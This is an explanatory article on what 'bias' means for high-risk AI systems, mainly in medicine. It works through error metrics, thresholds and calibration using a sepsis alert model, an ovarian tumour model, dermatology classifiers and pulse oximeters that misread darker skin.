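# Bias in high-risk AI systems: what the word means, how bias arises, and how it is measured, reduced and documented in medicine and elsewhere

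## How a high-risk AI system decides and how its errors are counted

An AI system is high-risk if its errors can seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. Examples include software that warns a hospital ward of a dangerous infection, picks out benefit claims for a fraud check, ranks job applicants, or estimates how likely a detained teenager is to offend again. Critics have called systems of each kind biased. To judge whether a system is biased, one has to know how it turns records about a person into a decision about that person, and how to count its errors.

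### What makes a use high-risk

Whether an AI system counts as high-risk depends on its use, whatever the technique behind it. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of guidance on the EU's AI law, gives the example of a tool that checks applications for sickness benefit and flags some as possible fraud. The tool counts as high-risk even though a human case handler takes over the flagged applications, because a flag alone can lead to scrutiny, delay or suspension of the benefit. The same page also lists software that decides which patients an emergency department sees first.

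The European Commission classifies a hiring tool as high-risk if it scores applicants' answers and ranks the applicants for interview, but not if it only finds a free slot in the calendar. Its *Law Enforcement* page also lists a reoffending score for a young suspect in custody as high-risk. The page excludes a forecast of where burglaries will happen, as long as the forecast doesn't identify a particular person.

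US federal agencies must ask whether an AI output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, health, job or access to services. Kupor (2026), the director of the government's personnel office, explained in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* that the AI is still the real basis for the decision if an official approves its output without going back to the underlying record.

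### From records to an alert

Sepsis illustrates the whole process well. It is an uncontrolled response to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and prompt fluids and antibiotics lower the death rate. Epic Systems, an American company that supplies hospitals with electronic record software, built a model that warns of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) cites Epic's own count of 731 hospitals running version 2 in August 2025.

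The builders of such a model start with the records of past patients and choose a target, the recorded quantity that the model will learn to predict. Staff don't record sepsis at the moment it begins, so the builders assemble the target from other entries. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), which tested version 2 at three hospitals around Boston, gives the criteria: staff ordered a culture of a body fluid, they ordered antibiotics, and the patient's score on a short checklist of organ problems rose by at least two points. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed, and who therefore got neither a culture nor antibiotics, counts as a patient without sepsis. Wong and colleagues call this a known limitation of every automated method of labelling sepsis.

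The next step is training, in which an algorithm searches the old records for combinations of entries that tended to go with the target. Version 2 uses 66 features from a pool of 900 candidate variables. It is a "gradient-boosted tree" model, a long series of small yes-or-no flowcharts, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones.

Once installed, the model scores every patient every 15 minutes on a scale from 0 to 100. A higher score means a higher risk, but 40 does not mean a 40% chance of sepsis. The system flags patients whose scores exceed a threshold. Epic suggested 25 as a starting point for evaluation, and each health system picks its own. When a patient is flagged, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treatment. The alert affects the patient only through the clinician's response, which may be to examine the patient, order tests, start antibiotics or dismiss the alert.

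### Counting the errors

Suppose a tool screens 1,000 patients for a disease, and 200 of them have it while 800 do not. The tool flags 160 of the patients with the disease and 80 of those without it.

| | Ill | Well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags, here 160 out of 200, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom the system flags, here 80 out of 800, or 10%. Medical papers more often report specificity, the share of people without the condition whom the system does not flag, which is 90% here. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 160 out of 240, or 67%.

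Sensitivity and positive predictive value are easy to confuse because both have 160 as the numerator, but their denominators differ. Sensitivity is calculated among the patients who are ill, and nobody on the ward yet knows who they are. Positive predictive value is calculated among the patients the tool has flagged, whom the doctor can identify. For that reason, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, consider positive predictive value the more clinically relevant of the two. An ill patient might reasonably care more about sensitivity, since it gives the chance that the tool will catch the illness.

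### Moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold flags more people, some ill and some well, so sensitivity and the false positive rate both rise. Positive predictive value usually falls because, if the scores are informative, people just below the old threshold are less likely to be ill than those above it. Raising the threshold does the reverse, with fewer false alarms and more missed patients, and a flag is more often right. A threshold of zero flags everybody in the table, which gives a sensitivity of 100%, a false positive rate of 100% and a positive predictive value of 20%.

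So where should the line go? Van Calster and colleagues argue that medical stakes should fix it, and object to the common habit of hunting for the threshold that maximises some statistical index. Their worked case is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and so helps a surgeon choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Call that probability p, the benefit of advanced surgery to a woman with cancer B, and the harm of it to a woman without cancer H. Advanced surgery is worth it on average when

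p × B > (1 − p) × H, which is the same as p > H / (H + B).

If the benefit of a necessary advanced operation is nine times the harm of an unnecessary one, the threshold is 10%. A surgeon who uses this threshold accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries, when asked, gave thresholds from 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold means accepting up to 19 false alarms per true case, and a 40% threshold means accepting up to three for every two true cases. These clinicians weigh the harms differently, so more data about tumours would not show which of them is right.

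Among 894 women with tumours, the model with a 10% threshold flagged 414 of the 434 malignant cases and 164 of the 460 benign ones, giving a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 36%. Someone who saw only the false positive rate might call the model poor, but most of that rate comes from a deliberate choice to miss very few cancers.

### Base rate and calibration

The base rate is the share of a group that has the condition. In the table above it is 20%. Now take the same tool, with the same 80% sensitivity and 10% false positive rate, to a population where only 20 people in 1,000 are ill. It flags 16 of the 20 ill people and 98 of the 980 well ones. Only 16 of its 114 flags are right, so positive predictive value has dropped from 67% to 14% although nothing about the tool has changed. In general, with base rate b, sensitivity s and false positive rate f,

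positive predictive value = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f).

This is usual in medicine, where most serious conditions are rare among the people a hospital checks for them. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the 31,951 hospital stays that Tuttle and colleagues studied. At a threshold of 25, the Epic model had a sensitivity of 62% and a false positive rate of about 12%. Only 14.5% of its flags were correct, or about six false alarms for every true one. Breast screening is similar, even with very careful readers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, summarises an interim analysis of a Swedish trial in which radiologists working with AI found about 6 cancers per 1,000 women and had a false positive rate of 1.5%, or roughly 15 false alarms for every 6 cancers.

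Accuracy, the most familiar measure, is also misleading when a disease is rare. If 20 people in 1,000 are ill, a tool that never flags anybody is right 98% of the time. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians, warns about this problem.

The error rate also depends on what counts as one case. The 14.5% figure comes from treating each hospital stay as a single case and using its highest score (for patients who developed sepsis, the highest in the eight hours before). But the model issues scores all day, so an hourly count is closer to what a ward nurse experiences. When Tuttle and colleagues checked, for each hour of each stay, whether sepsis followed within eight hours, positive predictive value fell to about 4%, or 24 false alarms per true one.

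A model is calibrated if, among the people to whom it gives a risk of 20%, about 20% have the condition. ADNEX failed a coarse version of this test. The probabilities it gave to the 894 women add up to about 353 expected cancers, but there were 434, or 23% more. It still ranked the women well. Given one woman with a malignant tumour and one with a benign tumour, it gave the higher probability to the woman with the malignant tumour 91% of the time. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability by 100 would leave the ranking unchanged, but no woman would ever reach the threshold for advanced surgery. Milder miscalibration can also mislead a surgeon, since a patient given a risk of 8% may have a real risk above the 10% threshold.

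### What an average can hide

An overall figure is a weighted average, so poor performance in a small group barely changes it. The sepsis model caught 62% of cases overall but only 35% (19 of 54) among patients under 34. Those 54 were about a twentieth of all 1,049 cases, so if the model had missed all of them, overall sensitivity would have fallen only from 62% to 60%.

With only 54 cases, the true figure could plausibly lie between roughly 24% and 49%, allowing for chance. Even the top of that range is well below the average. Within the young age group, the model ranked patients about as well as it did overall. But sepsis is rare in that group (0.7% of stays) and few young patients ever reach a score of 25, so a single threshold for the whole hospital misses most of those who have sepsis.

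Results can be split by age because age is in the record, but some groups are not recorded. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) used the name *hidden stratification* for unrecognised subsets of cases, such as an uncommon and dangerous form of a disease filed under the same label as the ordinary form. Its experiments on medical images found performance gaps of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) tested algorithms that search for such subsets automatically, and showed on synthetic and real medical images that they can expose gaps the available labels would have missed. Somebody still has to work out what the patients in a newly found cluster have in common.

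### Who builds the system and who uses it

Usually one organisation develops a system like this, and the hospital, benefit office, employer or police force that runs it makes further choices. EU law calls the developer the "provider" and the organisation that runs the system the "deployer". Epic chose the data, the target and the features. The hospital chooses the threshold, whether to retune the model on its own past patients, and who sees the alerts.

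The model's performance depends heavily on those local choices and conditions. Wong and colleagues evaluated version 2 on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own records. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37. Positive predictive value ranged from 13% to 26%. Differences in sepsis rates alone do not explain this range, because the health system with the lowest value had the second-highest rate of sepsis. In the first hour of care, the model also gives no reliable score until a blood count comes back. At the University of Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria for the disease in that first hour with no blood count available, so the model's performance there depends partly on how quickly the laboratory returns results.

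Something similar happened in Britain with Google's breast-screening system. It did well on 115,973 past mammograms, but *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial installation at 12 sites where the incoming data differed from the data used to build the system. Because of this distribution shift, the threshold needed resetting.

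A developer cannot check all this from its own offices, so much of the checking is left to the user. According to ASTP (2025), the US health department's technology policy office, 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Most of these hospitals had evaluated at least some models for accuracy and bias, but fewer had evaluated most or all of the models they used.

Suppose three people call such a system biased, but each means something different. One means that the probabilities it gives are too low for everybody. Another means that it misses most of the young patients who are ill. A third means that its target leaves out people whose illness no doctor ever treated, a problem that counting errors against that same target can't reveal. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false.

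## The different meanings of bias

Those three complaints describe different faults, and some uses of "bias" don't refer to a fault. The word comes from the Old French *biais*, a slant, and entered English through the game of bowls, in which an unevenly weighted ball rolls in a curve. Ghosh and Wilson (2025) give this history in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* and suggest that the word acquired its negative connotation in statistics from Ronald Fisher, who used it for the deviation of an estimate from the true value.

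### Statistical bias

The statistical bias of a procedure is the average difference between what it estimates and the truth:

bias = E[estimate] − true value,

where E means the average over many uses of the procedure. A blood pressure cuff that always reads 5 units too high has a bias of 5. A cuff that reads 5 too high half the time and 5 too low the other half has a bias of zero, although every one of its readings is wrong. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draw the same line between systematic distortion and random error, which balances out on average. Taking more readings helps with the erratic cuff and does nothing for the one that always reads high.

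The ovarian tumour model ADNEX was biased in this sense because its predicted probabilities of cancer were on average 9 percentage points too low.

Less bias isn't always better. Suppose a clinic has done 10 operations and wants to estimate its infection rate, which is really 15%. The share of those 10 patients who caught an infection is an unbiased estimate, but with so few patients chance throws it about, and its typical error is 11 percentage points. Now move that share halfway towards a national average of 10%. The new estimate is biased, because it averages 12.5%, yet its typical error is only 6 points. The rule behind this is

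mean squared error = bias² + variance.

The unbiased estimate has a mean squared error of 127.5 squared percentage points, all from variance. The biased estimate has a mean squared error of about 38, with 6.25 from bias and about 32 from variance. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic bias in autonomous systems*, point out that developers often choose a biased estimator because it reduces the total error in this way.

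### Inductive bias

No model can learn from examples without some prior assumptions. Suppose a sepsis model uses three yes-or-no facts about a patient: fever, fast pulse and low blood pressure. These define eight kinds of patient, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for labelling each kind "sepsis" or "no sepsis". If the hospital's records cover only six of the eight kinds, and patients of the same kind always had the same outcome, four rules fit the records perfectly. For each unseen kind, two of those rules predict sepsis and two do not, so the records alone cannot settle which prediction to make. The learning algorithm must therefore favour some rules over others before training, for instance rules in which each extra warning sign raises the risk.

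Machine-learning researchers call such a preference an inductive bias. *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues, 2026) quotes the computer scientists Dietterich and Kong, who wrote in 1995 that without bias every possible future outcome would be equally likely. But an inductive bias can be a poor one. For example, a model that assumes a fast pulse means the same thing at every age may perform badly on very old patients.

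Emory and Grossman (2026), in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice*, use a looser term, "positive-tendency bias", for any tendency towards the outputs that a system's makers intend. A spelling corrector needs this bias because it has to rate "the" above "teh" to be useful.

Engineers also use the word "bias" for two things unrelated to prejudice. In a neural network, a bias is a number added to the weighted sum of inputs, and training adjusts it along with the weights. In magnetic resonance imaging, the "bias field" is a smooth distortion of the image, particularly on older scanners. Correcting the bias in a brain-scan model may therefore have nothing to do with how the model treats different groups of patients.

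### Demographic bias

Demographic bias is a difference between groups of people in a system's decisions, errors or effects. It can exist where statistical bias is zero. Take a bedside sensor that estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood as a percentage. It reads 2 points too high for 20% of patients and 0.5 points too low for the other 80%. Its average error is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.

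Over this population, the sensor has no statistical bias. But suppose nurses give oxygen whenever the reading falls below 92. A patient in the smaller group with a true level of 90.5 shows as 92.5 and gets none. A patient in the larger group with a true level of 92.3 shows as 91.8 and gets oxygen slightly early. The dangerous error falls entirely on the smaller group. (Researchers have found that real pulse oximeters overestimate oxygen more often in patients with darker skin.)

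The statistical bias is +2 points in one group and −0.5 in the other, so the demographic bias in the readings is a gap of 2.5 points. The sensor's average error also depends on the proportion of patients from each group. In a hospital where the two groups are equal in size, the average error is 0.75 points. The hospital's technicians could remove it by subtracting 0.75 from every reading, but the gap would still be 2.5 points, with one group's readings 1.25 too high on average and the other's 1.25 too low.

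The reverse case is a sensor that reads 2 points too high for everybody. It has a statistical bias of 2 points and no difference in error between groups. It could still harm one group more than another if more of that group's members have oxygen levels close to the threshold for treatment.

A difference between groups need not be unfair. Ghosh and Wilson imagine a model that puts older adults and young children first for flu vaccine. It treats people differently by age because flu is more dangerous to these two groups, and they would be worse off if it treated all ages alike.

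### Under-representation and representational harm

Two nearly identical terms in the research literature have quite different meanings. Jarrahi and colleagues use "representation bias" for data with too many or too few examples of some group, and "representational bias" for distorted portrayals of people. The terms "under-representation" and "representational harm" are harder to mix up.

Under-representation means that the data contain too few examples of a group, or too little variety among them, for the model to work well on that group or for anyone to test whether it does. Checking only a group's overall share of the data can miss this. In *Bias by Design?*, Arias-Duart, Cardello and Cortés (2025) examined data from a Spanish research project on diseases of ageing. The project's Parkinson's study had balanced numbers of men and women in most age groups but notably few women in their eighties.

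Representational harm is harm done by portraying a group in a stereotyped or demeaning way, or by leaving it out. It can occur without any decision about a person. Researchers contrast it with allocative harm, in which a system withholds a resource or an opportunity from people because of who they are. Ghosh and Wilson repeat a list of five types of representational harm: stereotyping, disparagement, dehumanisation, erasure and unequal quality of service. Unequal service fits poorly on that list because it need not involve portraying anyone. For example, a speech recogniser that makes more mistakes with people who stutter shows demographic bias, since its error rates differ between groups, but it does not portray those people.

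Jarrahi and colleagues describe a study of 1.8 billion words from an online fiction-writing community that shows why the distinction matters. Men were heavily over-represented, and the writers tended to describe male characters through action and danger, and female characters through their looks and domestic life. Adding more stories about women by the same writers would even up the numbers but leave the stereotype in place, and a language model trained on the larger collection would probably learn it.

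Conversely, a group can be present in the data but not identified. In the Spanish project's study of hearing loss, the standard list of occupations had no entry for homemakers. After the researchers added one, 35% of the women and none of the men belonged in it. The omission also mattered medically, because noise at work is a cause of hearing loss and the researchers needed to know where people spent their days.

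### Whether the word should carry a moral judgement

Danks and London propose using "bias" neutrally, for any deviation from a standard. The standard may be statistical, moral, legal or of some other kind, and the speaker has to say which. They cite figures showing that women made up 7.8% of American aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures deviate from women's share of the population. Whether either is a moral bias depends on how jobs ought to be distributed and on how people came to enter those professions or stay out of them. Danks and London add that the aerospace figure is more likely to reflect discrimination, because American workplaces have historically discriminated against women and not against men.

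In this sense of the word, a system can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. A self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh may match driving in Pittsburgh very well but driving in the United States as a whole badly. Standards can also conflict when the law forbids a system to use a fact about people that helps it predict. If the system uses the fact, it deviates from the legal standard, and if it ignores the fact, its predictions deviate from the statistics. No version is unbiased by both standards, so somebody has to decide which matters more. Danks and London also allow for deliberate bias. Developers of a model that allocates health care might accept a statistical bias to avoid a moral one, by training the model on data that show the distribution of care they want so that it doesn't perpetuate the existing one.

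Others include the moral judgement in the definition. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum call a system biased only if it discriminates against some people systematically and unfairly. This excludes systematic errors with no unfair outcome and unfair results that fit no pattern. By their definition, the oxygen sensor isn't biased while it is in a laboratory and nobody acts on its readings.

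Arias-Duart and colleagues compared four definitions from general AI and from health care, and concluded that such definitions imply a normative judgement that the outcomes are undesirable or unjust. The four definitions still classify some real cases differently. One of the health definitions covers systematic errors that may harm "all or some patients", while the other covers algorithms that compound existing inequities in socioeconomic status, race, ethnic background, religion, gender, disability or sexual orientation. The sepsis model that missed most of the cases among young patients is biased under the definition about errors, but probably not under the one about inequities, because age is not on the list.

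There is a decent argument for the moral usage. Most people hear "biased" as an accusation, and the neutral usage makes it easy for a developer to evade criticism. A developer who receives a complaint about missed diagnoses can reply that every model is biased in some sense, which is true but doesn't address the complaint. Jarrahi and colleagues doubt that a neutral system is possible, and would rather ask which values a system promotes than how to make it free of bias.

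A moral definition, however, requires people to settle the ethics before they can report a measurement. An auditor who found the 2.5-point gap in the sensor could not call it a bias until everyone had agreed that it was unfair. Ghosh and Wilson add that researchers who take all bias to be bad set themselves an impossible task, since people's choices affect a model at every stage of building it. They recommend keeping "bias" and "harm" apart. Their own account of bias as something like having an opinion is less helpful, because it fits the people who label training data but not a sensor.

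The neutral usage works better for measurement, because two people who disagree about whether the gap is unfair can still agree that it is 2.5 points. The drawback is that they must then argue about fairness openly and name the standard they are using.

### The main classifications and their uses

Several groups of authors have sorted biases into kinds. Their lists look like rivals, but they were written for different jobs.

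| Classification | Kinds of bias | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman and Nissenbaum | Pre-existing, technical, emergent | Helping designers see when unfairness got in |
| Danks and London | Training data, focus, processing, transfer, interpretation | Deciding whether to respond, and at which step |
| Schwartz and colleagues | Systemic, statistical, human | Getting organisations to look beyond data and software |
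| ISO/IEC | Human cognitive, data, engineering decisions | Giving developers shared terms for finding and treating unwanted bias |

Friedman and Nissenbaum sort bias by when it arises. Pre-existing bias comes from society or an institution and exists before the system does. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology or from design choices. Emergent bias appears during use, when the users or their circumstances differ from what the designers expected.

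Danks and London classify biases by where they arise between data and decision. A deviation can come from faulty training data, from the information the algorithm uses or ignores ("focus"), or from the algorithm's own workings ("processing"), as with the deliberately biased estimate of a clinic's infection rate. A hospital can also cause one by using a system outside its intended setting, for instance by moving it from a research hospital to a rural clinic. Interpretation bias arises when users misread an output, as when a nurse takes a sepsis score of 40 to mean a 40% chance of sepsis. The scheme is useful for repairs because a known bias at one step can sometimes cancel a bias at another. For example, developers who know how their data are skewed can skew the processing the other way.

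In their voluntary guidance for organisations, Schwartz and colleagues complain that most work on bias stops at datasets and algorithms. They think people overlook two kinds of bias, which Digital Watch's *Socio-technical approach is needed to mitigate bias in AI, NIST report argues* explains. Systemic bias comes from institutions that operate in ways that disadvantage certain social groups. Human bias can come from how people fill in missing information, for example when officials draw conclusions about people based on their neighbourhood.

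*Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, separates desired bias, which a system needs to meet its objectives, from unwanted bias. According to Singapore Standards eShop's *TR ISO/IEC TR 24027:2026* (2026), Singapore's biomedical and health standards committee adopted the report unchanged as a 2026 edition.

ISO has more than one definition of bias. Schwartz and colleagues quote one from statistics, "the degree to which a reference value deviates from the truth". Emory and Grossman quote another, a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people or groups". The oxygen sensor is unbiased on average by the statistical definition but biased by the one about treatment. Taken literally, the definition about treatment covers every working classifier, since a sepsis alert, for example, is supposed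 to treat patients with sepsis differently from other patients. This is presumably why the technical report adds the adjective "unwanted".

Even the term "statistical bias" is broader in some schemes than in others. Schwartz and colleagues make it one of three main kinds of bias. ISO/IEC lists it as one item under data bias, next to non-representative sampling. Emory and Grossman use it to cover poor sampling, faulty measurement, bad labels, models that fit their training data too closely or too loosely, and patterns that change over time. A hospital that asks a supplier to check for statistical bias should therefore say what it wants measured.

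### Inaccurate, unfair and unlawful

Emory and Grossman wrote their primer for *Judicature*, a journal for judges and lawyers, who need to know whether an AI system's results are inaccurate, unfair or unlawful. They use a loaded die to illustrate the difference between bias as a tendency and bias as unfairness. A gambler who secretly uses a die weighted to land on six cheats the other players. A class of students may build an identical die because their teacher has promised the whole class a better grade for rolling sixes by any creative means. Both dice have the same physical bias, but the gambler's use is unfair because the other players expect a fair die.

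Unlawful bias is a narrower category still. American courts recognise two main forms of discriminatory bias. Disparate treatment means deciding against a person because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a rule that looks neutral has discriminatory effects on a protected group. If the 20% of patients whose oxygen the sensor overstates are people with cold fingers, the sensor is inaccurate and dangerous, but discrimination law probably doesn't cover the fault. If they are mostly people of one race, a claim of disparate impact becomes conceivable, even though the error rate is the same. The size of the gap between groups wouldn't decide the case by itself, since Schwartz and colleagues found that American regulators and courts have no uniform approach to measuring impermissible bias in lending, housing and employment.

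Emory and Grossman also state that discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias, but that statistical bias need not be discriminatory. The first claim goes too far if statistical bias means E[estimate] − true value. Danks and London's example of the forbidden fact is a counterexample: an employer's model could use applicants' sex to predict accurately how long they will stay in a job, and the employer could still break the law by rejecting women on that basis. The claim is more plausible in the primer's broader sense of "statistical", but then a test of average error does not test for discrimination.

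### How researchers use the word

Jarrahi and colleagues sorted AI researchers' papers by computer to try to find out what the researchers mean by bias. They searched titles, abstracts and keywords for "bias" and found 16,464 papers. Removing duplicates, older papers and those in other languages, and then filtering by AI terms, left 6,520. The team analysed the abstracts with a topic model, which finds sets of words that tend to occur together and treats each abstract as a mixture of those sets. The model produced 39 topics. The team discarded 15 because they changed from one run to the next, and two coders rejected six more as incoherent or irrelevant, which left 18.

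The team grouped these into four themes. Papers on *algorithmic bias* mostly treat bias as an error to minimise or a parameter to tune. Those on *application-specific bias* cover fields such as medicine, computer vision and security. Those on *data bias* examine the quality and coverage of training data, and those on *social and ethical bias* examine discrimination and accountability. Across the themes, the team saw two conceptions of bias, a technical one in which bias is a persistent departure from accuracy and a sociotechnical one in which it is a departure from fairness between social groups.

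In the medical papers, bias usually means anything that systematically pulls a study's conclusions away from the truth. This can mislead clinicians, because a "high risk of bias" in a review of the evidence for an AI tool may refer to flaws in the design of the studies and not to how the tool treats different patients.

This is good evidence that the word has many uses, but weaker evidence that researchers disagree. A search for "bias" also returns papers on network parameters and distorted brain scans, and the researchers who wrote them may not disagree with anyone about discrimination. The split into two conceptions is also rough. The team puts the data theme on the sociotechnical side, even though that theme includes papers on search algorithms that deliberately favour promising solutions. The team acknowledges that many topics mix the two conceptions. It also read mainly abstracts and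 didn't directly search PubMed, the main index of medical research.

To avoid mixing unrelated meanings of bias, Ghosh and Wilson included only papers about bias connected with human identity. They reviewed 189 papers published over ten years at four leading AI venues, most of them about language models and similar systems. By their count, 155 of the papers (82%) gave no working definition of bias. Of these, 61 offered only examples, such as a translation program that assumes a doctor is a man, and 94 offered only a mathematical measure. The sample is incomplete because the reviewers screened only the first 250 search results for two of the venues. Most of the papers (151) studied gender bias, and 138 of those treated gender as binary.

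The figure of 82% sounds worse than it is, because a formula is a kind of definition. Only 61 papers, about a third of the total, gave examples alone, with neither a definition in words nor a formula. But the papers with formulas tend not to justify the standard those formulas contain. One paper in the review measures gender bias in image search by the difference between the numbers of men and women in the results. If a search for "doctor" returns 80 men and 20 women, the difference is 60% of the images, and only an equal split would score zero. Comparing the results with the actual share of women among doctors might give a different amount of bias for the same 100 images.

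## How bias enters through samples, instruments, targets and use

A gap between groups can enter an AI system through the people in its data, the instruments that measured them, the target the model learns to predict, or the way staff use the finished tool. The source matters because a fix for one often does nothing for another. Adding patients to the data won't correct a faulty sensor, for example, and a model that has learned to predict the wrong thing will still predict it after the sensor is fixed.

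### Too few examples of a group

A learning algorithm typically searches for the rule that makes the fewest errors over all its training examples, so a small group has little influence on the result. Suppose the examples are 1,000 photographs of skin lesions, 950 on light skin and 50 on dark skin. Rule A misclassifies 4% of the light-skin lesions and 40% of the dark-skin lesions, while rule B misclassifies 8% and 10%. Rule A makes 38 + 20 = 58 errors and rule B makes 76 + 5 = 81, so the algorithm picks A. With 500 photographs of each kind, A would make 220 errors and B only 90, so the algorithm would pick B. A more flexible model could learn a separate rule for dark skin, but it would have only 50 photographs to learn it from.

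Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) measured such a gap in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*. They assembled 656 photographs of lesions, each with a laboratory diagnosis, and ran existing skin cancer programs on them. One program, DeepDerm, caught 69% of the cancers on the lightest skin and 23% of those on the darkest. Each group had just under 50 cancers, so the percentages are rough, but chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that wide. Further training on the new photographs closed the gap between light and dark skin, which suggests the programs had lacked examples of dark skin.

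Dermatologists also did worse on dark skin in that study. Developers often ask dermatologists to label photographs by eye, so a larger collection labelled that way would also contain their mistakes. Biopsy results avoid these labelling errors, but they exist only for lesions that somebody found suspicious enough to remove.

Genetics has a similar shortage. *Bias-Mitigated AI as a Foundation for Resilient and Effective Health Systems* (Da Silva, Birminghamm and colleagues, 2026), a policy paper from the Pan American Health Organization, estimates that 80% of the participants in the studies behind many genetic tests are of European descent, compared with 16% of the world's population. The resulting risk scores are most accurate for that group. Ziad Obermeyer, a health researcher at Berkeley, described the same problem with geography in an interview carried by the Health Podcast Network. He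 said that most of the data comes from Palo Alto, Boston, and Rochester in Minnesota, whose patients don't represent the rest of the country.

A sample can also mislead when the ill and healthy people in it differ in some way besides the illness. In the Spanish research project on diseases of ageing, Arias-Duart and colleagues found that the healthy volunteers tended to be younger than the patients, because healthy older people were hard to recruit. A model trained on such data can reduce its errors by treating age as a sign of illness, but it will then flag healthy 80-year-olds and miss 55-year-olds in the early stages of disease. In the project's hearing study, the healthy volunteers had more education than the other participants. More educated people tend to work in quieter places, so a model could fail to separate the effects of schooling, noise and disease.

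A developer can detect these faults by comparing the people in the data with the people the tool will serve, including by combinations of traits such as age and sex, and then reporting error rates for each group with confidence intervals. The usual remedy is to recruit more participants, which is slow. Most participants in the Spanish project lived in cities because the hospitals were there, one study drew its patients from a private hospital, and the researchers had to shorten some protocols because participants found them too demanding. Synthetic examples can help for a while, but da Silva and colleagues do not consider them a substitute for real patients.

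### Records that are missing for a reason

People included in the data can still have gaps in their records. These gaps cause bias when the chance of a gap depends on a person's group or health. For example, suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 100 with diabetes. If doctors test 90% of group A and 60% of group B, without regard to who seems ill, they find 90 cases in A and 60 in B. A developer who treats "no test" as "no diabetes" gets rates of 9% and 6% instead of 10% for both, and the model will learn to predict less diabetes in group B.

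Dropping the untested people works here, since 90 out of 900 and 60 out of 600 are both 10%. But suppose doctors test only 300 people in group B, mostly those with obvious symptoms, and still find 60 cases. Dropping the untested people would then give group B a rate of 20%, twice the true figure. The right way to handle missing test results therefore depends on why they are missing, and the records seldom include the reason.

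Checking the system's accuracy on the same records can't reveal the problem, because the missed cases are counted as healthy there too. A hospital can compare how often each group gets each medical test, then test a random sample of the people who have no result. The developer can also use that sample to correct the problem, because it gives an estimate of the true rate of disease among people doctors would not otherwise have tested.

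### How pulse oximeters misread darker skin

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines red and infrared light through it. Blood that carries oxygen absorbs the two colours in different proportions from blood that doesn't, so the device can use the ratio between the two signals to estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin that carries oxygen. Skin pigment interferes with this estimate. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* describes an experiment on live pigs in which pigment made the red signal less responsive to changes in oxygen. When the oxygen level drops, the signal from pigmented skin changes too little and the reading stays too high.

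A 2020 study in the New England Journal of Medicine brought the problem to wide attention. Its main result, as reported in *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, was that 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients with a reassuring oximeter reading of 92% to 96% had an oxygen saturation below 88% when their blood was tested. A doctor who sees only the oximeter reading may send such a patient home.

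That comparison used race as a stand-in for skin tone. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, measured skin tone itself, with a light meter on the back of the hand. They studied 903 patients in 24 English intensive care units and deliberately over-recruited people with darker skin. Staff put two of five fingertip oximeter models on each patient just before drawing arterial blood for a laboratory measurement. They collected 11,018 pairs of readings. The National Health Service had supplied these models to people with covid-19 at home, with instructions to seek medical help at a reading of 94 or below.

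At the same true oxygen level, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on typical dark skin than on typical light skin. When the true level was 92 or below, they missed far more cases on dark skin, showing a reading above 94 in 7.6% to 62.2% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 1.2% to 26.9% on light skin. False alarms were less common on darker skin, so the effect resembles a change of threshold. If a device reads 1.5 points too high, a user who plans to seek help at a reading of 94 in effect does so at a true level of 92.5. A changed threshold doesn't explain the whole effect, because the devices also tended to be worse at telling low oxygen from normal on darker skin.

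Manufacturers' usual accuracy figure doesn't show this gap. It is a root mean square error, whose square is bias² + variance. A device might have a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, and read on average 0.75 points too low on light skin and 0.75 too high on dark skin. Its root mean square error would be √(0.75² + 2²), about 2.1 points, for both groups. But if the random errors follow a bell curve, a patient with a true level of 92 would get a reading above 94 about 8% of the time with light skin and 27% of the time with dark skin. Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*, reports a figure of 1.6% across diverse skin tones for a new sensor. The sensor may be very good, but that figure alone doesn't rule out a difference between groups.

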